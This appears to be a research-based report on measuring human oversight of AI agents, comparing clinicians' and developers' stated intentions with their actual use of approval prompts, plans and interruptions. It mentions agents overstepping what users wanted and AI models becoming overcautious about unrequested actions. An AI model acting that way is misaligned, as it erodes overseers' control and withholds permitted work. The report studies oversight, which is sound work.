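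Human involvement took two forms. In one, the AI made suggestions and a person decided. In the other, the AI screened applicants first and a person chose among those who passed, so that person never saw the applicants whom the AI had wrongly rejected. Job seekers valued the second form almost as much as the first, at 0.257 against 0.287. Some may simply want a person to decide, which is a legitimate preference. Others may have assumed that the person could correct the AI's wrong rejections, which was impossible under this arrangement.

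Job seekers are subject to these decisions and do not oversee them, but a hospital could use the same study design with its clinicians. If the clinicians valued approval equally whether 2 or 10 of every 1,000 orders were harmful, the committee would have reason to doubt that they wanted it mainly to catch errors.

### What the description leaves out

In most vignettes, respondents give up nothing to get more control. Bracic and colleagues told respondents that every visit cost the same, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards left out the delay and effort of real appeals. Their job seekers also had to choose one system from each pair, even if they would have rejected both. These designs make sense for studying what applicants and patients value, but overseers have to spend their own time using a control.

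A typical question to clinicians might be: "An AI agent orders follow-up tests. Should a clinician approve each order?" This leaves out the workload, the error rate and any alternative to approval. A fuller version could include that the agent proposes 200 orders a shift, each takes 30 seconds to read, and about two would harm a patient. Clinicians could then choose between approving every order, approving only repeat scans and irreversible orders, and reviewing a sample the next day.

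On these invented figures, approving every order takes 100 minutes a shift, in which a clinician reads 198 sound orders and two harmful ones. Many clinicians would think the time well spent. Their answer would be much more useful than a "yes" to the short question, though it would still be a prediction of what they would do. The hospital should take the real figures from a pilot. It can also include minutes per shift as a feature in a conjoint experiment to learn how much time clinicians would give up for more control.

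Extra information can also lead respondents towards an answer. Faas and colleagues told the participants in their grading workshops that AI systems come into use only if they are very good, which makes their errors hard to detect. That describes the job fairly, but the researchers also told them that "people are not able to increase the accuracy of the AI systems". This sentence may partly explain the participants' later preference for filtering the tests. A good vignette describes the overseer's working conditions and lets respondents judge for themselves whether oversight helps.

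### Three students and 156 scenarios

Developers of AI agents face a similar problem when they collect human judgements on whether an agent should ask permission. To compare AI models' decisions with human ones, Pochampally (2026) had three unpaid computer science students label 156 short, invented scenarios for *DelegationBench*. Each scenario contained a user's instruction, some context and one action an agent proposed. The students decided whether the agent should act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

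All three students agreed on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and gave three different answers on the other seven. The majority chose "act" in 69 scenarios and "ask permission" in 71. A developer who kept only the majority labels would not see that nearly half of them came from a split vote. The students' confidence ratings were also hard to compare, since one student averaged 3.30 out of 5 and another gave a 5 to all but one scenario.

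Pochampally therefore rightly treats the labels as an "informed reference point" and not as ground truth or a measure of what users in general prefer. The scenarios do not come from real deployments, and the students could choose "ask" without having to answer a stream of permission requests. The labels are still useful for finding disagreements between the students and the models. When the user had not requested the proposed action, the students' votes for acting fell only from 81 to 53 per cent, whereas the models almost stopped acting. A rule that made agents ask about every unrequested action would be stricter than these three students wanted.

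Agreement with the labels is also weak evidence that an agent asks for the right reasons. Pochampally wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words, and it agreed with the students' majority more often than eight of the ten models did. The rule was also tested on 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one important feature, such as whether the user could undo the action. Its decision changed in only 9 of them. However, 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also differed in some other way.

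Pochampally found that equivalent rewordings of the question changed how often an AI model chose to act by as much as 52.5 percentage points. The study did not test this on the students, but anyone who surveys overseers can run the same check by giving random halves of the sample different wordings.

### Checklist for a methods section

- Find the exact question and compare it with the headline result. A rating of trust, support or importance is not a request for a particular control.
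- Check who answered and in what role, and whether they would do the overseeing themselves.
- List the answers on offer, and check whether the researchers merged any of them afterwards.
- See whether the description gave the AI's performance. If it didn't, respondents had to imagine it.
- Look for the workload: cases per shift, time per case and the share of cases with a fault.
- Check that the control had a cost and that respondents could choose at least one realistic alternative.
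- For each effect in a conjoint experiment, find the reference level and the range of levels. Check also whether the outcome was a choice or a rating.
- Look for disagreement behind the average, including split votes and effects that change with the AI's error rate.
- Compare the analysis with the preregistration, a plan that researchers file before they examine the data, if there is one.
- If the paper leaves any of this out, ask the researchers for the full questionnaire before citing the result in a requirement.

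## Compare what people say with what they do

A clinician can read a well-designed questionnaire carefully, answer it honestly and still not do what she said she would. This matters to the hospital committee because the second line of its argument assumes that clinicians who ask for an approval step would use it. Researchers in economics, political science, sociology and medicine have asked people about a choice and then checked what they did when they faced it. Very little of this work involves AI, but it gives a fair idea of which answers match what people later do.

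### What people say they would pay

Economists often need to value things that nobody buys, such as a cleaner river, so they ask people what they would pay. The answers tend to be too high. Hypothetical bias is the difference between answers about an imagined choice and behaviour in the real one. Some of the definitions collected in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) cover only amounts of money, while others cover any inconsistency between stated and revealed preferences. Researchers usually measure the bias by dividing the hypothetical value by the actual one.

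In 28 studies that used the same method to elicit stated and actual payments, the median ratio of stated to actual was 1.35, which is like saying $27 and paying $20. A few ratios were much higher. Other reviews report larger figures. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which uses 462 observations from 87 studies, finds that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* reports an average ratio of 3.2 but a pooled estimate of only 1.79. Its ratios range from 0.7 to 11.8, so in some cases people paid more than they had said they would. According to the same review, the hypothetical and real surveys often differed in method, so part of the apparent bias may come from comparing unlike studies.

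The ratios vary too much for anyone to correct a survey by dividing its answers by a standard number. If clinicians say they would spend 100 minutes a shift approving orders, dividing by 1.35 gives 74 minutes and dividing by 3.2 gives 31. Both ratios also come from questions about money, and people may misjudge their future time by more or less than that.

Better survey design can reduce the bias. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that it was smaller in choice experiments and in surveys that used any of three techniques. "Cheap talk" means warning respondents, before they answer, that people tend to overstate. "Consequentiality" means telling them that their answers may affect what happens. A certainty follow-up means asking how sure they are, so that researchers can discount a hesitant yes. The hospital could use consequentiality by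 promising clinicians that it will pilot whatever they choose on their own wards, if it intends to keep the promise.

Health economists have studied whether people take up what a survey predicts they will, which is closer to the committee's problem. In *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018) pooled six studies that compared real decisions with predictions from discrete choice experiments, which are closely related to conjoint experiments. The predictions were right for 88 per cent of the people who chose the option, but for only 34 per cent of those who did not.

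Suppose that 50 of 100 clinicians would use an optional approval step. At those rates, a survey would correctly predict 44 of the 50 users but would also count 33 of the 50 non-users as users. Of the 77 clinicians it predicted would use the step, only 44 (57 per cent) would do so. Of the 23 it predicted would not, 17 (74 per cent) would not use it. With an even split like this one, the committee could rely on the survey's predictions of non-use more than its predictions of use.

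### Swiss votes and German job applications

The best result for surveys comes from Switzerland, where until 2003 some municipalities held referendums on individual immigrants' applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and voted in secret. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, surveyed 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities about invented applicants, who varied on seven attributes much like those on the leaflets, such as age, education and country of origin. The researchers then compared each attribute's effect on the survey answers with its effect on the real votes.

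In the referendums, applicants from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. No other attribute mattered nearly as much. A paired conjoint survey, in which respondents saw two applicants side by side and accepted or rejected each, came closest to this pattern. On average, its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the real effects.

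| Survey design | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Respondents who accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Paired vignettes | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | not possible |
| The same, with students and university staff | 7 | 28 | not possible |

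The single vignette looked most like the real leaflet, yet it missed the penalty for origin almost entirely. Hainmueller and his co-authors suspect that respondents who saw one applicant at a time paid less attention, because so many of them accepted everyone. A hospital that wants realistic answers should therefore focus more on having clinicians compare options than on making the questionnaire look like the agent's screen. It should also survey the people who will do the overseeing, because the university sample did so badly.

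Even the best design predicted totals poorly. It implied that voters would reject about 21 per cent of the actual applicants, but they had rejected 37 per cent. A similar survey of clinicians might correctly show that they care more about checking repeat scans than checking bookings, yet greatly misjudge how many scans they would check.

In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) got a much worse result from a test that was stricter in one respect, because it compared employers' answers with their own actions. They sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded which ones led to an invitation to an interview or assessment. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey, without mentioning the earlier applications, and 480 employers completed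 it, each rating eight applicants.

A Turkish name cut an applicant's chance of a real invitation by 7 percentage points but made no difference in the survey. Employers might have been hiding a prejudice that is illegal and embarrassing, so Forster and Neugebauer also varied a less sensitive trait, whether the applicant had dropped out of higher education. Dropping out lowered the chance of an invitation by 5 points in the survey, but in real hiring it had a small positive effect that could have been chance. The survey matched real hiring no better among respondents who took their time or who scored low on a scale of socially desirable answering, or when the researchers limited the comparison to employers who took part in both parts of the study.

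The Swiss survey recovered the relative weights but not the total. The German employers said they would invite 59 per cent of applicants and actually invited 54 per cent, which is close, although the survey included some applicants with weaker school certificates. However, the weights they reported were wrong. In a well-made paired survey, relative weights are therefore more likely to be accurate than totals, but a committee cannot assume that they are.

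There is no settled explanation for the difference. The sensitivity of the topic cannot fully explain it, because Swiss respondents openly penalised Turkish applicants. Forster and Neugebauer speculate that surveys may work better for decisions that take little time or money than for inviting an applicant to interview, which takes both. If they are right, surveys are poorly suited to approval steps, which take up the clinician's time at every order.

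### Doctors who knew the right answer

Medicine has the closest thing to a test of whether overseers check when they say they will. Researchers train healthy local people, called standardised patients, to present the same symptoms to many doctors, who don't know which of their patients are part of the test. For *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* (2017), Sylvia, Xue and colleagues sent standardised patients to village clinics, township health centres and county hospitals in three provinces. Each patient complained of a fever and a cough that wasn't getting better and, if the doctor asked, described other classic signs of tuberculosis. The researchers counted a visit as correct if the doctor ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test or referred the patient elsewhere, even if the doctor also prescribed useless drugs.

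Some weeks later the researchers returned to the village and township doctors with a vignette of the same case. One researcher played the patient, and the doctors were to proceed as they would with a real one. They managed 81 per cent of the vignettes correctly, compared with about 36 per cent of the real visits. The difference between what professionals do correctly in a vignette and what they do with a real case is called the know-do gap. Sylvia and colleagues write that every comparison of vignettes with standardised patients has found one. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* (Daniels, Kwan and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors in Delhi ordered appropriate tests 62 percentage points more often in vignettes than in practice.

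A clinician who tells the committee that she would check every order is much like a doctor answering the vignette. She is trained to recognise a bad order, and she describes the right action while someone is listening. But the bad order will arrive unannounced, during ordinary work. In both settings the extra step usually finds nothing, because most patients with a cough and fever do not have tuberculosis and most of the agent's orders would be sound. The standardised patient also serves as a seeded error, a known fault that testers place among ordinary cases to measure the detection rate.

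Workload does not explain why the doctors in China left out the test. When the standardised patients arrived, village clinics had about 0.5 patients waiting on average and township centres had about one. Doctors spent around 11 minutes on each visit. Giving hospital clinicians enough time to check orders removes one reason for not checking, but it does not ensure that they will check.

The comparison is weak in several places:

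- The vignette tested knowledge. Nobody asked the doctors whether they wanted to order X-rays, and a person who has asked for a task may be keener to do it.
- Clinics could earn money from selling drugs, which gave doctors a reason to keep patients and prescribe. The hospital's clinicians gain nothing comparable by letting a bad order through.
- The doctors had to think of tuberculosis themselves. An approval prompt puts the order in front of the clinician and the agent waits for her answer, so she can hardly forget to respond, though she can respond without reading.
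- No village clinic had an X-ray machine. Township centres with the machine and someone to run it did better by 18 points, but the doctors without one could have referred the patient and mostly did not.
- Each doctor saw a stranger once. Some may have meant to wait and see, and 11 per cent asked the patient to come back.

For these reasons, the committee should not use 45 points as an estimate of how far its own clinicians would fall short. A professional's correct answer to a described case is evidence of competence, but it does not establish what she will do in routine work.

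### Clean hands

Hand disinfection resembles an approval step. Staff must do it many times a day, it interrupts their work, everyone agrees that it matters, and skipping it once rarely has a visible result. In *Do task and item difficulty affect overestimation of one's hand hygiene compliance?*, Lamping, Tomsic and colleagues (2022) asked 93 doctors and 225 nurses at six German hospitals how often they disinfected their hands at five moments in patient care. Trained observers recorded what staff in those hospitals did on ward rounds.

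| When staff should disinfect | Doctors: reported | Doctors: observed | Nurses: reported | Nurses: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before touching a patient | 81% | 57% | 82% | 65% |
| Before an aseptic task, such as changing a dressing | 93% | 32% | 93% | 56% |
| After exposure to body fluids | 98% | 52% | 96% | 63% |
| After touching a patient | 88% | 75% | 88% | 74% |
| After touching the patient's surroundings | 71% | 56% | 77% | 67% |

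Doctors were not as careful as nurses when observed, nor were both groups most careful around body fluids and aseptic tasks. A manager who relied on the questionnaire alone would have got both points wrong. Doctors overstated their compliance most where they complied least, but this pattern became weaker and statistically uncertain when the researchers accounted for the greater room to exaggerate a low rate.

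The survey and the observations did not track the same individuals, and only about three in ten invited staff answered the survey. But the observers worked openly, which probably improved behaviour and made the gap look smaller. The gap varies widely at other hospitals. Lamping's team cites a Thai study in which staff reported 82 per cent compliance and observers recorded 23 per cent, and a recent German study in which the figures were 77 and 75 per cent. Overstatement is common but not inevitable, even for a dull, repeated safety task.

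These were reports of past behaviour, which people could at least try to remember, whereas intentions concern behaviour that has not happened yet. Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues (2006), in *Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour*, reviewed ten studies covering 1,623 health professionals and found that intentions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in other people, which is moderately well. *Assessing mental health clinicians' intentions to adopt evidence-based treatments* cites an average correlation of 0.53 across 422 studies of all kinds, so intention accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in behaviour.

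However, how well intentions predict behaviour depends heavily on who measures the behaviour. In one study of hand hygiene in the review by Eccles and his co-authors, nurses' intentions correlated at 0.39 with what they later reported doing, but at only 0.09 with what observers saw, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Most studies still rely on self-report, including seven of the nine that link intention to behaviour in *What are health professionals' intentions toward using research and products of research*. If the hospital runs a pilot and then asks clinicians whether they read the prompts, it will mostly learn whether their answers are consistent with their earlier ones.

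### Instructions or examples

Overseers can also give poor answers because they find it hard to put what they want into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose lotteries for them. The researchers gave one agent the person's choices and another the written instructions. Each agent then tried to predict 13 new choices by the same person.

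The agent given the person's choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the agent given the person's instructions was right 71 per cent of the time. The difference is statistically significant but small, amounting to less than half a choice in 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65 per cent of the time, so the choices added 9 percentage points and the instructions added 6. An agent given only two choices predicted as well as the one given the instructions, if those choices came from the more informative questions.

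Ellis and Huang attribute most of the difference to how participants wrote down their preferences. When an AI model described each person's preferences from the same 13 choices, an agent that followed the description scored 73 per cent, not significantly different from the score of the agent given the choices themselves. The information in the choices could be put into words, but the participants had trouble doing it.

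They were also poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of people and instructions for 28 per cent, and the two methods tied for the rest. The researchers asked everyone to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance. A committee therefore learns little by asking clinicians whether they would rather write rules for the agent or train it by example.

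The experiment did not test for hypothetical bias, because participants' bonuses could depend on how well the agents chose. Survey respondents have no such financial stake in their answers. Lotteries are also unusually simple, with known prizes and odds. Clinical orders involve more considerations, and a clinician might find those even harder to describe. But she can also write "always ask me before a repeat scan for a patient with kidney disease", and an agent could watch her for a month without seeing that case. A sensible approach is to ask clinicians for their rules and then have them decide on a couple of dozen real orders. The committee can then ask them about any decisions that don't match their rules.

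### Where to expect a wide gap

The gap widens when a task takes more effort, as a study of data sharing in Hungary shows. In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) used survey answers from 769 people about whether they would donate their social media data to research, on a scale from 0 to 10. Nine months later, they asked the same people to do it. Consenting took little more than a click, and 62 per cent did so, but only 21 per cent finished the tedious process of downloading their files and uploading them again. Of those who had answered 10, about 35 per cent donated. The long wait probably explains some of this, but not all. In an earlier study that Kmetty and Stefkovics describe, researchers made the request at the end of the survey, and while about 80 per cent of people were willing, only about a third completed the donation.

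Social approval also leads people to overstate what they do. Respondents claimed to disinfect their hands and ignore applicants' names more often than they did, and both are things a decent professional is expected to do. "I would check the AI's work" is the same type of answer, since few clinicians would want to tell their employer that they would approve orders without checking them.

The effect of repetition is harder to determine, because none of these studies varied repetition alone. Survey answers matched behavior far more closely among the Swiss voters, who marked a ballot from time to time, than among the German doctors, who faced the same small chore all day, but the two groups also differed in many other ways. Only a longer trial can show whether checking declines over weeks and months.

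The gap between what people say and what they do tends to be narrower when they compare concrete options side by side and when they have experience with the choice. ISPOR's *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019), a press release from a society of health economists, describes a study in which choice experiments predicted choices resembling real healthcare decisions. The predictions held only when the analysis allowed for differences between people in what they wanted and how consistently they answered. Experience with the treatment explained some of those differences. But experience doesn't always close the gap, since the German recruiters judged applicants for a living.

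For the follow-up agent, this means giving some weight to clinicians' rankings of the orders they most want to see, but very little to a promise to read all two hundred, because reading every order is admirable, takes effort and has to be done repeatedly. If a survey had made the committee 80 per cent confident that clinicians would use the approval step, it might reasonably lower that figure to 50 per cent. With the other three steps in the argument still at 80 per cent, its confidence in the whole argument would fall from about 41 per cent to about 26 per cent.

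### When behaviour is the worse guide

The committee should take account of what clinicians say rather than build whatever their behaviour implies. In practice, the German employers preferred applicants with German names. A hiring tool trained on those decisions would discriminate, and many of the employers would be ashamed of it. Their survey answers failed to predict their decisions but better described how hiring ought to work. Forster and Neugebauer similarly recommend keeping such surveys for their original purpose of studying people's norms and judgements.

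What people do also depends on the obstacles they face. In the Hungarian study, fewer than 10 per cent of the least educated participants completed the donation, compared with more than 30 per cent of graduates, although education had made no significant difference to willingness. Kmetty and Stefkovics think technical skill may be the reason. Social media sites kept changing their pages, so the download instructions did not always match what people saw. Some of those who gave up probably wanted to take part but could not work out how. Others were half-hearted from the start. People who began the upload but abandoned it had averaged 5.4 on the willingness scale, compared with 7.2 for those who finished.

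Any record of overseers at work has the same ambiguity. Suppose the follow-up agent's screen has "approve" already selected, and a clinician with a full waiting room accepts 60 orders in five minutes. The log would look the same whether she trusted the agent or wanted to check the orders but had only five seconds for each. A designer who read the log as a preference and removed the approval step would be treating the effects of a bad screen as the clinician's considered view. Approval rates from coding agents are ambiguous in the same way.

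A person's choices can also conflict with one another. Some of Ellis and Huang's questions test for a well-known inconsistency. Many people prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize to a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice the preference should not flip. The agent that learned from choices had its biggest advantage in predicting the people who showed such patterns most often, including their inconsistent choices. Whether it served them better depends on whether they would stand by those choices after someone pointed out the conflict, which the experiment did not test. Ellis and Huang note that a person's true preferences may be unclear where stated and revealed preferences diverge.

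A hospital can learn more by combining the two kinds of evidence. It could show a clinician 20 orders she approved during a busy shift, give her time to read them the next morning, and ask which she would approve again. If she stands by all 20, the log is a fair record of her judgement. If she would now stop five, something about the shift kept her from stopping them, and the hospital should look at the number of prompts, the layout and the time allowed. Her morning answers are also stated preferences, given with no patients waiting, so she may be stricter than she would ever be on the ward. The hospital should change the conditions she blames, then check whether she stops more bad orders on her next busy shift.

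## Observe how overseers use the controls they have

Software developers who decide whether a coding agent may edit a file or run a command already do a version of the job the hospital group has in mind for its clinicians. There is more field data on them than on any other overseers of AI agents, because researchers have surveyed them about this work and the software logs what they do. Developers are also a favourable case for oversight, since they understand the technology better than most people and can often test or undo an agent's changes.

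### What developers say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, followed by a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Some questions allowed several answers.

| What respondents said about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
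| They pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

More people claim to pay close attention than to read carefully, so some must count something less than reading, such as glancing at the file name, as close attention. Reading deletions closely and skimming the rest could be a sensible use of limited time. But the self-reported 47.7 per cent is probably too high, as the self-reported rates of hand disinfection were. The researchers likewise suspect that more than a third have grown less careful. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said that after many similar requests "I stopped caring".

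*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey with 203 respondents, separates checking an agent's code from checking its actions. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a clinician who reads scan reports carefully will check the agent's orders as carefully.

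Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

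Much of developers' oversight happens away from the approval prompt. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company, and found that they oversaw agents by setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers talked most about the final review and rarely watched in real time, perhaps because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. One read and approved "every single line" of serious work, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

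People also misjudge how well they have checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some knew when they were cutting corners, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said that when busy, they might not even notice doing so. The researchers then gave 36 people short programming tasks with a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a silent defect, one that the supplied checks did not reveal.

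Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but the extra step was often generic, such as rerunning the supplied example, and could not expose the defect. The success rate ranged from 8 to 75 per cent depending on the task, so the overall rate is weak evidence about other work.

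One type of self-report was informative. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. Comparing ratings between people was much less useful. A hospital that asks clinicians about their checking should ask how thoroughly they checked a particular order rather than how confident they are, and compare each answer with the same clinician's other answers.

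### What the usage data show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how people used the coding agent's controls. In the table, a shell command is a typed instruction that can do anything from listing files to erasing them, and a plan is the agent's written proposal for a task, submitted before it edits anything.

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
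| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts bypassed | 25% |

Many of the rules are broader than they look. A rule that lets the agent run any Python program in effect lets it run any command, because a Python program can issue commands. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of users allow every shell command outright and another 43 per cent allow an interpreter such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. On the first reading, nearly half of all active users had given the agent almost unrestricted access to the command line, and on the second, about a quarter had.

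These settings also affect the 97 per cent approval rate, because it covers only the prompts that still appear. A user who has written rules allowing the commands she trusts should mostly see requests that are less routine, and approving 97 per cent of those would be more worrying. But the users most tired of prompts may have bypassed them, leaving more patient users in the figures. Without knowing which effect is larger, nobody can say how users would treat a full set of prompts.

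Bypassing prompts can be reasonable if the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82 per cent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in such a setting. Anthropic's figure does not separate sandboxed sessions from those on a computer holding customer data.

Anthropic published the figures to explain a change of default in August 2026. Claude Code used to ask users before most edits and commands. According to *permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's product documentation, interactive terminal sessions now generally start in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions instead of the user. Users can still approve each action themselves in "Manual mode", which remains the starting mode for organisations using the configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Logs from before and after August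 will therefore show a jump in automatic approval even if no user's preferences changed.

### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves nothing by itself

An overseer's approval rate depends on what the agent proposes as well as on how carefully she checks. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 990, or 99 per cent.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused (of 10) | Safe requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate |
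|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only the dangerous ones | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Also refuses some safe ones she does not want | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | about 0.3 | about 29.7 | 97% |
| Refuses only safe ones she does not want | 0 | 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Three of these reviewers have the same approval rate, but one catches every dangerous request and another catches none. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses, then:

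share refused = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

With an approval rate of 97 per cent, the left side of the equation is 0.03, but the right side still has three unknowns. If more than 3 per cent of requests are dangerous, reviewers must be missing some of them. Otherwise, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether they are missing any. If 10 per cent of requests were dangerous, for instance, a reviewer who refused 3 per cent of all requests could catch at most three in ten of the dangerous ones.

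Dangerous requests are probably much rarer than that. For an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic collected real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and found only 52. That count doesn't give a rate, but Anthropic says it is small because each case required catching the agent attempting something dangerous in a real session. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, yet still takes the 97 per cent to suggest that many users approve by reflex. They may, but tests with known dangerous commands provide better evidence. In Anthropic's own experiment with 1,053 paid testers, most approved a dangerous command.

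A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. The rate was 93 per cent in the earlier post, so the share of prompts that users refused fell from 7 to 3 per cent. Users may have become less attentive, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the two figures may cover different mixes of users.

### What the rejected plans add

Users of the same product rejected plans 13 times as often as permission prompts, so they don't simply approve whatever Claude Code shows them. The difference fits the view that people use a control when it gives them a real decision to make. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language before work starts, while a permission prompt may show one cryptic command partway through.

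But plans differ from prompts in other ways that could produce the same gap:

- More plans may deserve rejection. A vague request can lead to many reasonable plans, and the user may want a different one.
- Rejecting a plan costs little. The option in the current version is "No, keep planning", after which the user says what to change. That is closer to editing a draft than to blocking a danger.
- Plans probably arrive less often, so users have less chance to tire of them.
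- People who ask for a plan may be more careful to begin with, or may save plans for difficult work.
- Approving a plan can remove later checks, since the first option offered also switches the session to auto mode. A user who knows this has good reason to read the plan closely.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found another reason. Developers assumed the agent would follow its plan, and relied on the plan instead of a fuller review. This would be an efficient way to supervise agents if they always followed their plans, but a developer who checks only the plan will not notice when an agent departs from it.

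An experiment could separate some of these explanations by showing the same people the same faulty step, sometimes in a plan and sometimes in a prompt. If they caught it more often in the plan, the format would be helping. The patient who receives four repeat scans would be a good case for the hospital to test, because a plan would list all four scans together, while separate prompts would show them one at a time.

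### Do experienced users supervise worse or better?

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

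One reading is that users become less careful as the agent keeps getting things right, which human factors researchers call automation complacency. Anthropic prefers the reading that experienced users have found a better way to supervise, in which they watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, pointing out that even experienced users do nothing to intervene in more than 90 per cent of turns.

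The rise in interruptions may not make up for the lost approval prompts. Suppose a turn produces five prompts and a user refuses 3 per cent of prompts at random. She refuses something in about 14 per cent of turns (1 − 0.97⁵). If she switches to automatic approval, she loses all those refusals, and four extra interruptions per hundred turns replace fewer than a third of them. Whether that matters depends on whether her refusals were stopping anything dangerous.

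Users seem to interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than danger. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and the most common were supplying missing technical context or corrections, at 32 per cent, and the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, at 17 per cent. Some users stopped the agent because they already had enough help. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65 per cent of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, and 34 per cent when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

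The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The study, published on 18 February 2026, covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the product had presumably left. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each action partly because that was the default.

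Counting interventions is a poor test of supervision, because both a rise and a fall can be interpreted as good signs. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this fall as a sign of progress, but it interprets a rise among experienced customers as a sign of active monitoring. Either interpretation may be correct, but the count alone can't confirm it.

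Independent logs show the same problem. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that developers had agreed to share. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns but pushed back after 45.7 per cent, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. An approval rate does not count any of this oversight. Yet users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they wrote it together, and the agent's code introduced about 3.2 times as many security flaws per line. The flaw counts come from an automated scanner, and the kinds of project may have differed. *AgentLogs* (2026), a larger collection of agent sessions, notes that the *SWE-chat* sample also leans towards successful sessions.

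Better evidence would come from cases where the two readings predict different behaviour.

| What to compare | If care has lapsed | If supervision has improved |
|---|---|---|
| Where people approve automatically | As often for irreversible actions as for harmless ones | Mostly for actions they can undo, or in a sandbox |
| Time spent before approving | About the same whatever the risk | Longer for risky requests |
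| When people interrupt | After the damage | Before it |
| Known faults that the same person catches over time | Fewer | As many or more |

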